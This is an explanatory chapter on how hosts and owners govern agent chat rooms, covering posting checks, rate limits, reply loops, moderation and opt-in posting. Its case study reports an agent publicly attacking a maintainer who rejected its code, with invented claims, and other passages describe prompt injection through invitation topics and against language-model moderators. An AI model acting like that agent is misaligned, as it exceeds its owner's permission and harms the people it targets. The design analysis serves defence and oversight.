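An agent's owner can restrict what the agent does with a message it has read, but only the room's host can keep the message out of the room. The host's software can check who is posting, whether that agent may write at that moment, how much it has posted recently and how long the message is. Once a message is posted, a moderator can remove it or ban its author. Unlike moderation, the host's checks don't depend on what a message means, so ordinary software can enforce them even against an agent that somebody has manipulated.

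### Who may write

Technocore's ordinary rooms have no admission check, so anyone who can fetch a web address can post. Its mailboxes accept only signed messages, which leaves out agents that can't compute a signature but admits anyone with a newly made key. In an owned room, the host also checks the signer against a list:

1. An agent creates a room with a name that begins with "d-" and registers its own public key as the room's owner. The host accepts the claim only if nobody has claimed the room already.
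2. From then on, the host rejects every post unless the room's owner or a key on the owner's list has signed it.
3. Only the room's owner can change the list, again with a signed request.

The list is a note of at most 8,192 characters and each key takes up 56, so it can hold 143 keys with spaces between them. FLOP Labs allows ownership only of "d-" rooms so that nobody can take over an ordinary room that other agents already use. But a "d-" room is open until somebody claims it, and a stranger could claim it before its creator does. The *agent-chat* manual therefore tells agents to claim a room as they create it. Anyone can still read an owned room, because the list controls only writing.

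Parley admits only invited agents, but the specification on Docs.rs sets no limit on invitations. A stranger who knows an agent's public key can invite it to any number of rooms. When the agent lists its rooms, it sees each room's topic, which can contain up to 256 characters of the stranger's text. The stranger can therefore use an invitation to send the agent a prompt injection, even if the agent never accepts the invitation.

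Roomcomm, another small chat service, lets anyone with a room's address post unless the room has a write key. It restricts invitations more than Parley does. According to its entry in the software directory Glama, an agent can send another an invitation, called a "knock", only if both have posted in the same room with their keys. The sender also needs a key verified through Telegram and can send only a limited number of knocks per day. A stranger could meet the first condition by posting once in a public room where the target is active, but the daily limit would still apply.

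Agent Rooms is a separate project from Parley, despite the name of Parley's software package. It requires a person to issue and accept every invitation, and each invitation works only once. An injected message therefore can't make an agent join a room without a person's approval, but the agent's owner has to spend time on every invitation.

### Turns and expiry in Parley

The creator of a Parley room posts first. The agents that have accepted then post in the order they were invited, and the turn returns to the creator. With five agents and the default limit of 40 messages, each agent can post eight.

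If the fourth agent crashes after its third message, the others carry on until its next turn, at message 19. By then the first three agents have posted four messages each and the other two three each, and the remaining 22 messages never appear. Parley has no time limit for a turn, so the room stays stuck until the creator closes it or it expires, by default after 24 hours.

Slow agents can run out of time even if nothing breaks. If the agents' timers aren't coordinated, an agent that checks the room every four hours takes two hours on average to notice its turn. A 40-message exchange has 39 of these waits, which would take 78 hours in total, so a 24-hour room would expire after about 13 messages. If the agents checked every thirty minutes, the whole exchange would take just under ten hours.

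The agent whose turn it is can also close the room, so one manipulated participant can end the conversation for everyone. If no invited agent accepts, the turn returns to the creator after each message, so the creator could fill all 40 turns alone. This contradicts a note in the specification that such a room can't get past turn zero.

A chat room in *askills*, a collection of tools for agents, gives turns only to agents that raise a hand, and the host decides the order. The room has no time limits because language models can be slow, so an agent that raises its hand and then crashes could presumably hold up the rest.

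### How often and how much an agent can post

Technocore limits each network address to 30 posts and 120 reads a minute, and to 20 new rooms a day. The limit on posts works like a bucket of 30 tokens. Each post uses one token, and the host adds another every two seconds. An agent that has been quiet can therefore send 30 messages at once and about 60 in its first minute, but only 30 in each minute after that. When an agent runs out, the host tells it how many seconds to wait. FLOP Labs puts the wait time in the text of the page because agents often don't see the HTTP headers, where web services usually put it.

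A posting limit tied to nicknames would fail because an agent could type a new name for each message and get a fresh allowance. A stranger could also use up another agent's allowance by posting under its name. Limits tied to public keys would prevent this impersonation, but anyone can easily make new keys, so these limits work better in rooms with a list of permitted keys.

Limits by address are imperfect too, because many agents can share an address and one person can use several. If 20 agents share an office connection, each can post only once every 40 seconds on average. Somebody who rents ten servers can post 300 messages a minute. Technocore also has no limit per room, so a hundred addresses could send 3,000 messages a minute to one room.

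The host also has to identify each sender's address correctly. Many hosts put a proxy, an intermediate server that filters traffic, in front of their own server. All requests then seem to come from the proxy, and Technocore's default settings would give all senders one shared allowance. The proxy can pass on each sender's address in a header. But if agents can also reach the host directly, they can put a different false address in that header each time and get a new allowance for every request. FLOP Labs advises hosts to use the header only after they have blocked all requests that bypass the proxy.

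A proxy's defences can also block agents or their messages. Bot detection would turn away nearly all of Technocore's users, and an SQL injection filter might reject a message because it contains "SELECT * FROM".

The limit on new rooms protects a shared resource, because Technocore allows only 5,120 rooms in total. Once they all exist, nobody can create another, though agents can still post in the existing ones. One address would need 256 days to fill an empty service, and 256 addresses would need one day, if they posted in each room often enough to keep it open.

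Size limits save space in the reading agent's context as well as on the host's disk. An agent new to a Technocore room fetches up to 50 messages of 4,096 characters each. At four characters of English per token, a common estimate, that is about 51,000 tokens. A full 40-message Parley room could contain about 164,000 tokens.

These limits affect some languages more than others. An agent that can only fetch web pages has to fit its message into a web address of about 16,000 bytes. This is enough for 4,096 plain English characters, but a Chinese character takes nine bytes there, so the agent can post only about 1,800 of them.

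### What Moltbook's limits achieved

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find out when its rules changed, and compared activity in the weeks before and after.

| Date (2026) | New rule | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
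| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes visible | Spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |

The paper concludes that hard limits work, but some of its figures don't support this well. Posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6 per new agent, so almost all of the 88% drop came from comments and other actions. The 3.6 average is also above the limit of three, so the host can't have enforced that limit strictly over the period counted as the first day. New agents almost stopped commenting, even though the rule allowed 20 comments. In the same week, comments across the whole forum fell below 10,000 a day during a wave of bulk posts, which may explain much of the drop among new agents.

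The cryptocurrency rule is also hard to assess, because other posts fell almost as much as the posts it prohibited. Crypto posts in "general" fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, or by about 83%, while other posts there fell by about 79%. The crypto share of all posts there therefore fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. It later dropped to 15.1%, then rose to 53.1% after 25 February.

The spam figures may understate how well the puzzle worked, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts that were still waiting for verification. These made up two-thirds of all posts after the change. Verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while all posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629. If the unverified posts stayed hidden, the puzzle kept readers from seeing most of the increase.

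### When replies multiply

Even well-meaning agents can flood a room by answering each other. Suppose *n* agents read every message, and each answers a message from somebody else with probability *q*. A message draws (*n* − 1)*q* replies on average, and each reply can draw more. The exchange tends to grow if this average is greater than one and dies out if it is less than one.

| 11 agents | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.05 |
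|---|---|---|
| Average replies to each message | 2 | 0.5 |
| New messages in round 5 | 32 | 0.03 |
| New messages in round 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| Average total, including the first message | 2,047 after ten rounds, and still growing | 2 |

With *q* = 0.2, there is an 11% chance that nobody answers the first message and a 16% chance that the exchange dies out at some point. Otherwise it keeps growing until something else stops it. With *q* = 0.05, the exchange almost certainly ends soon. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of malicious skills in coding agents, proves for the same kind of model that the chance of activity in round *t* is at most the average number of replies per message raised to the power *t*. For *q* = 0.05, the chance of activity in round ten is therefore at most 0.1%.

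The tipping point is *q* = 1/(*n* − 1), which is 10% for 11 agents and 1% for 101. A calm room can therefore become unmanageable as more agents join, even if none of them changes its behaviour.

In the model, agents decide about each message separately. An agent on a heartbeat may instead read ten messages and write one reply, which slows the growth. If 11 agents wake every thirty minutes and post at most once per visit, the room gets no more than 22 messages an hour. Technocore's rate limit would let 11 agents on separate addresses post 330 messages a minute.

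Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of Moltbook threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Only 0.5% reached a third level of replies. Their data missed some nested comments, and until March the checklist that agents followed on each visit didn't include looking for replies to their own posts.

If agents answer only when a message mentions them, the number of replies no longer depends on the size of the room. A message that mentions *k* agents draws *ka* replies on average, where *a* is the chance that a mentioned agent answers. If every message mentions one agent and *a* = 0.5, the average total is two messages, including the first, whether the room has 11 agents or 1,000.

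But if two agents always answer and mention each other under this rule, each message draws exactly one reply, so the exchange continues endlessly without growing. A message that mentions all ten other agents can still set off ten replies at once.

Shapira and colleagues produced such a loop by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. A slow loop may therefore go unnoticed because it uses so few tokens. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

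A long exchange is not always a loop. The researchers had earlier shut down one agent because it seemed unable to stop, then found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's and began posting its source code, but it resolved the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

Parley prevents growth by having each message give the turn to only one agent, and its message limit ends any loop. Some developers leave such limits out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports possible endless loops in 47 of the 6,549 agent projects scanned. Unlimited retries, unlimited tool calls and agent chats without a turn limit together accounted for 69.1% of the findings.

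### Moderators and bans

*VIRENA* (2026), a research platform whose discussions can include people and agents, has an automated moderator. A researcher writes each rule as a list of keywords, a text pattern or an instruction to a language model. When a message breaks a rule, the moderator flags it, deletes it or shows its author a warning. It can also ban an author after a set number of violations.

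Banning agents after a fixed number of violations is unfair to those that post a lot. Suppose a moderator wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and bans an author after three flags. An innocent agent would then be banned after 300 messages on average. An agent that posts twice a day would reach that number in five months, but the busiest Moltbook account in Exame's sample, which made 410 posts a day, would reach it in about 18 hours. A limit on the share of an agent's messages that are flagged would be fairer.

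Automated moderators can disagree widely. In *When Agents Talk*, a language model classed 1.48% of Moltbook posts as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues used nearly the same definition but compared posts and comments with labelled examples, and classed 7.2% as malicious. The two sets of messages differed, but a host would still need to test a classifier on its own room before letting it delete anything. A language-model moderator is also open to prompt injection, so someone might trick it into deleting another agent's messages.

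People can check flagged messages, but this takes a lot of time. The classifier in *When Agents Talk* flagged 41,793 posts in 17 days, or about 2,460 a day. If a volunteer needed one minute for each, checking a day's flagged posts would take 41 hours, or about five people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the malicious posts would take a little over three hours. A burst of 5,000 posts in one minute would add 83 hours of work, unless the volunteers could delete identical posts together.

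Other participants could help by downvoting bad messages, but agents on Moltbook rarely do this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. On posts, the number of downvotes was 0.6% of the number of upvotes, while on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes.

Bans achieve little where people can easily create new accounts. On Technocore, a banned sender could return with a new nickname or key within seconds. A host could ban the sender's network address instead, but this would also exclude other agents that share it, and the sender could switch to another address. Moltbook's limit for new agents makes returning less useful, because each new account should get only three posts on its first day. Someone who registers 1,000 accounts would still get 3,000 posts that day, so the host also needs to limit registration.

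*x0x* leaves blocking to each recipient, whose software silently drops messages from blocked keys. A blocked sender can make a new key, but this is less of a problem than on Technocore because unknown senders can't trigger actions.

In a Technocore owned room, removing a key from the list stops its holder from posting, but the holder's earlier messages stay. A host may also need to stop everybody at once, for example during a runaway exchange. Agent Rooms has paused and stopped states for this, so nobody has to work out first which agent is at fault.

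### Open, allowlisted and invitation-only rooms

| | Open | Allowlisted | Invitation-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Technocore's lobby | Technocore's owned rooms | Parley |
| Who can post | Anyone | The room's owner and holders of listed keys | Invited agents that have accepted |
| Who can read | Anyone | Anyone | Participants, at least by design |
| What it protects | Newcomers' freedom to take part | Readers from strangers' spam and injected messages | The same, and the privacy of the conversation |
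| Whom it excludes | Nobody in advance | Newcomers and agents that can't sign | The same, plus outside readers and latecomers |

Allowlists and invitations make Sybil accounts harder to use, but only if the person who admits participants checks who runs them. Without that check, five approved keys may belong to one person. Whoever controls admission can also exclude critics as easily as spammers, which matters most in a room that claims to represent the views of many agents.

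An open room suits questions from strangers, while an allowlisted room is better for information that other agents will act on. A bus company could use both, taking questions from anyone in an open room and posting delays in a second room where only its own agents can write. Nadia's agent could then check for delays without reading strangers' messages, and strangers could still report a missing bus in the open room.

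## Permission to post

A room's software can check that a message is short enough and comes from an approved key, but it can't check whether the agent should have posted it. That depends on whether the agent's owner, the room's host and the people mentioned in the message would allow it.

The owner decides whether the agent may speak in public on their behalf, and the host decides whether agents may post in the room and on what topics. The people a message describes have a say mainly over private facts about themselves. None of these parties can give permission for the others. Nadia's credential let her agent post in "transit", and the room accepted its message mentioning her dialysis, but she had never agreed to tell strangers about it. If the agent had revealed the bus driver's illness instead, Nadia's agreement would not have been enough.

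A workable rule is that an agent needs a person's agreement to publish private facts about them, but not to criticise what they did in public. If people could veto everything written about them, nobody could publish criticism. Criticism should still be accurate, and the person criticised should ideally have a chance to answer before the agent posts it.

### What an owner can allow

Under opt-in posting, an agent posts publicly only in rooms where its owner has turned posting on. In other rooms it may read, but it reports anything interesting to its owner and not to the room. An owner who turns posting on can still limit it in several ways.

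| Form of permission | Owner's time | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting off (the default) | None | All public posts, useful ones included | Nothing |
| Standing permission for one room | A few minutes, once | Posts anywhere else | Private or false statements in that room |
| Replies only when mentioned | A few minutes, once | Posts that nobody asked for | Whatever a stranger can draw out with a question |
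| Approval of each post | 20 minutes a day | Posts the owner reads and rejects | Posts the owner approves unread |

The last row assumes that Nadia's agent uses its full allowance of 20 messages a day and that she spends a minute on each. A busier agent can write more messages than its owner has time to approve. An early version of Moltbook's skill file allowed 10 posts and 50 comments an hour. An agent that used this full allowance would produce a draft every minute, day and night, and its owner would have to review drafts without a break.

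Having an agent answer only when mentioned takes the owner almost no effort, but it lets strangers decide when the agent speaks. Ash disclosed its owner's emails in reply to a request, so this rule would not have prevented the disclosure.

These forms also work in combination. Nadia could give standing permission for bus times in "transit" and ask to see everything else first.

If the owner's rule is only in the agent's instructions, the model can overlook it or a stranger can talk the agent out of it. If the software holds every draft until the owner releases it, a manipulated agent can write a bad post but can't publish it. Like an output filter, this works only if the agent has no other way to publish.

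### Instructions to join in and instructions to stay quiet

Moltbook's skill file tells a new agent to add the forum to its heartbeat so that it doesn't "forget to participate". The file says that without a reminder, the agent's profile will sit empty and other agents will wonder where it went. It compares a good participant to a friend who texts the group chat regularly.

The file tells agents not to spam and to follow very few others. But it has no advice on what to keep out of a post, and one of the requests it suggests to owners is "Post about what we did today". An agent that had spent the day on its owner's tax return could respond by posting about the return. The file refers to another document for when to notify the owner, but it doesn't include a step for the owner to approve a post.

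*The agent-rooms skill*, the manual for Agent Rooms, the service where people must issue and accept every invitation, teaches agents when not to act. An agent wakes when somebody mentions it, not on a timer. It checks its inbox, claims a task before starting, does the work, records a short status and marks the mention as handled. Only one agent answers each mention. If a task involves another owner and is still pending, the agent does nothing. It also treats anything from other owners' agents as untrusted.

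The difference partly reflects what the services are for. Agent Rooms is a place to get work done, so an unnecessary message wastes the other agents' time. Moltbook is a social forum, and if every agent there waited for a mention, none would start a conversation. An owner who installs Moltbook's file can therefore expect the agent to look for reasons to post, and may want to add limits.

agentroom (2026), an unrelated tool for several agents working for one operator, has advice on when to ignore the room. An agent that is alone should skip the announcements, and no agent should keep checking for news in the middle of a task. A post has to be structured and actionable, because otherwise it is noise in another agent's context. Nothing enforces these conventions.

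The tool's own software discloses more than this advice suggests. When a session ends, it automatically posts a summary that includes the session's opening request. During the session, it can show other agents a label based on the owner's latest prompt. This is reasonable among agents that share an operator and trust each other, which is the only setting the developer recommends. In a public room, these features would publish an owner's words even if the model itself posted nothing.

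OpenClaw's defaults are closer to those of Agent Rooms. In group chats, an agent normally answers only when somebody mentions it. Under the default SOUL.md, the file that sets an agent's personality, the agent should be careful with anything public, ask first when in doubt, and remember that it does not speak for its owner. But both the owner and the agent can rewrite the file.

Developers of AI models give similar advice about actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, asked its user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. A public post deserves the same caution, since archives may copy it within minutes.

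### What hosts allow

The English-language Wikipedia approves bots task by task. The operator describes the planned edits in a public request, where other editors can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group can then allow a trial, usually limited to a fixed number of edits or days, and editors check the results before the bot gets full approval. An operator who wants the bot to do something substantially different has to make a new request. The operator stays responsible for the edits, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

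This procedure suits repetitive work such as fixing links. An agent in a conversation can't list its messages in advance, but a host could still approve a purpose, such as reporting bus delays, and watch the agent for a week before making the permission permanent.

Other communities refuse agents altogether. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Its *Contributing guide* allows people to use AI to understand the code, look for ideas or proofread their comments, but agents may not open issues, submit code or comment on the project's pages. A person who used AI has to understand the result and take responsibility for it. The guide cites the core developers' limited time as a reason for rejecting low-value AI contributions.

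A ban on agents is hard to enforce if they don't identify themselves. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he had been lucky because the agent he dealt with was identified as one on its own website.

A host that lets anyone edit hasn't necessarily agreed to every use by agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a community-edited developer wiki as a message board for about two months, and that its moderators began deleting the pages in June.

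### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The following sequence of events comes from the agent's log and Shambaugh's four blog posts about the case, all four of which the AI Incident Database lists as reports.

1. Shambaugh found a small speed improvement for Matplotlib and wrote it up as a task for newcomers. According to his second post, in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), this took him longer than making the change would have, but he wanted beginners to have something to practise on.
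2. The agent submitted the change. Its log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), claims that the new code took 13.18 microseconds where the old code took 20.63.
3. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors.
4. The agent searched his record on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. It found that he had made similar speed improvements himself and used this to accuse him of hypocrisy. Its post of about 1,100 words also called him insecure and prejudiced.
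5. The agent published the post on its own website and linked to it under the closed request. The log puts the time from submitting the code to this point at two hours.
6. The agent later apologised in the same thread and on its blog, but left the attack online. It also continued to submit code to other projects.

The log lists an appeal to the other maintainers as a possible next step after the public attack. An appeal would not have harmed Shambaugh and might have settled the matter. The maintainers later discussed the improvement and decided against it because the gain was fragile and depended on the machine.

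About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its post without his account of what happened. Ars Technica then published, and later retracted, an article with quotations he had never written. In his third post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh reports that the magazine admitted an AI tool had generated the quotations. The agent's apology could not have prevented the comments or the article.

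### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the fourth post about the case on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, includes long extracts from the operator's statement.

The operator described the agent as "a kind of social experiment" in fixing scientific software. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. This sensibly kept the operator's personal data out of its reach, but it didn't protect anyone else.

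The agent had instructions to set its own reminders, look for projects, submit code and respond to comments. It was also supposed to blog often, so that the operator could read progress reports on a public website instead of receiving messages. A private log would have served the same purpose, and only the operator would have read the attack.

The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but let it keep running.

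The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which contains a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it is right. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game". The file contains no instruction to attack anyone, but it also lacks the standard file's advice to ask before doing something public. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared, and the agent was free to edit the file itself.

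### What remains unverified

Nobody has publicly confirmed who the operator is. *Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's main record of the case, does not identify the operator or the underlying model. The operator claimed to have switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

Read literally, one sentence in the operator's statement says that the operator did tell the agent what to say. It comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

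Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval at 75%. He gives 20% to an operator who ordered or approved it, and 5% to a person pretending to be an agent. These are his personal estimates, and each piece of evidence behind them has limits:

- The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack about eight hours in. One person could hardly have typed for that long, but somebody could have stepped in for the hour or two that mattered, as Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss.
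- The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. This suggests that the operator didn't write the attack by hand, but they could still have asked for it.
- The SOUL.md in the operator's statement matches the one in a post by the agent, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent.
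- For the possibility of a human impostor, Shambaugh cites an estimate that people were behind 54% of Moltbook activity. This appears to be Li's unreliable estimate from posting times.

Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might publish a hit piece on its own, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do so and remain in full control.

### Which permission was missing

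If the operator's account is true, the operator had given the agent general permission to publish but never approved this post. The agent reported to its operator, at least about comments, and the operator told it to stop asking. Opt-in posting alone would not have prevented the attack, because the operator had turned blogging on. Permission to post about code but not about people might have prevented it.

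Enforcing even that would have taken some care, because the agent published its website with the same commands that programmers use to upload code, and it needed those commands for its work. The operator could have let it upload code freely but required approval for changes to the website.

The agent also lacked Matplotlib's permission. The day after the attack, Larson (2026) wrote in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the project already had a clear AI policy, which the agent had ignored in its request. The guide's current wording may be newer. In his first post about the case, in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh described a rule requiring a human in the loop who could show that they understood the code. The agent's submission broke that rule. But Matplotlib had no control over the agent's website, where the attack appeared.

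Criticising Shambaugh's decision did not require his agreement, but the post went beyond criticism. The agent had searched elsewhere on the internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh called the post defamatory in February, but told Weiss in March that he did not consider it libellous, because the false parts were not seriously damaging. He also wanted people to remain free to protest in this way, though he would not apply the same standard to a machine playing a role.

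If the owner did order the attack, the agent had only its owner's permission. An approval step protects other people from an owner who is careless, but not from one who is malicious. Hosts and the law have to provide that protection, and both depend on being able to identify the owner. Shambaugh believed that identifying this one would take a series of subpoenas, starting with one to GitHub.

### Objections to opt-in posting

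Owners may approve posts without reading them. The operator who wrote "you respond, dont ask me" is an extreme example, since they no longer wanted to be asked at all. Hospitals have had a related problem for decades. Studies of prescribing software have found that doctors override between about half and nearly all of the drug-safety warnings they see. Many of those warnings are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them can be right, but the habit makes it easier to miss one that matters.

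Draft posts would probably have the same effect on an owner. If one draft in 1,000 reveals something private and Nadia reviews 20 a day, she would see a bad one about every 50 days. Few people would still be reading carefully after approving roughly 1,000 harmless drafts.

The remedy is to ask her less often. A filter as accurate as the one in Luo and colleagues' study would flag about 50 of those 1,000 drafts, with a 93% chance of including the bad one. That is about one draft a day, which Nadia could read properly. The filter's accuracy was measured on Moltbook posts and might not hold for her agent, so she should also check a few unflagged drafts from time to time.

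Delay matters more for some posts than for others. If Nadia checks her queue every twelve hours, a draft waits six hours on average. A report that the 8:10 is late would be useless by then, but the attack on Shambaugh could have waited a day, since it concerned a few millionths of a second of running time in a charting library. Owners can therefore let urgent, low-risk messages through automatically and hold back anything that criticises a person.

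Nadia could limit the urgent messages to a fixed format with a bus route, a scheduled time and a delay in minutes. Her software would fill in these three fields and reject anything else. The messages could then go out immediately, without approval, and would have no room for a remark about a clinic. The values could still be wrong, so she should check where the agent gets them.

An agent that stays silent may also withhold a useful discovery, such as a serious bug that affects hundreds of other people. Under opt-in posting, the agent can still tell its owner, who can publish the finding or send it privately to someone able to fix the problem. Some owners will ignore these messages, and then the discovery is lost.

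How much readers lose when agents stay silent depends on the room. After the spam wave on Moltbook, more than half of posts got no comments, so readers there might have lost little if many of them had never been posted. Comments are an incomplete measure, because a reader can use a warning without replying to it. Readers lose more from silence in a room for sharing delays or software faults, so owners have a better reason to turn posting on there.

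Opt-in posting is still the better default because an owner can publish a withheld message later, though it may have lost some value, but can't reliably take back a published one. The rule works best if the owner has to choose a room and a kind of message when turning posting on. A single switch for all public posting would have given MJ Rathbun's operator the same result.

### Deciding on one draft

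Suppose Nadia has given her agent standing permission to post delays in "transit", using the fixed format, and wants to approve anything else. One morning, the agent reads her messages and drafts this:

"The 8:10 was nine minutes late today. Marek, the driver, told my owner that the company has sold its only spare bus."

Anyone can read "transit", and its host allows agents to post travel information. As on Technocore, authors can't delete their messages.

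| Question | The delay | What Marek said |
|---|---|---|
| Who will read it? | Passengers and their agents, who can use it at once | The same people, and possibly Marek's employer |
| What does it contain? | A fact that Nadia observed | A private remark that nobody has checked |
| Who has given permission? | Nadia and the host | Neither Nadia nor Marek |
| Could Nadia withdraw it? | No, but a correction would repair most mistakes | No, and a correction would not protect Marek |

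The agent's software posts the delay immediately and puts the second sentence in Nadia's queue because that sentence doesn't fit the format. The software doesn't have to recognise that the sentence is sensitive.

Removing Marek's name from the sentence would not be enough, since his employer knows who drives the 8:10. Nadia could ask him whether he minds, but he might agree only out of politeness, and she still wouldn't know whether the story was true. She therefore rejects the sentence and, without mentioning Marek, asks the bus company whether it has a spare vehicle. If the company answers, she can post its reply.
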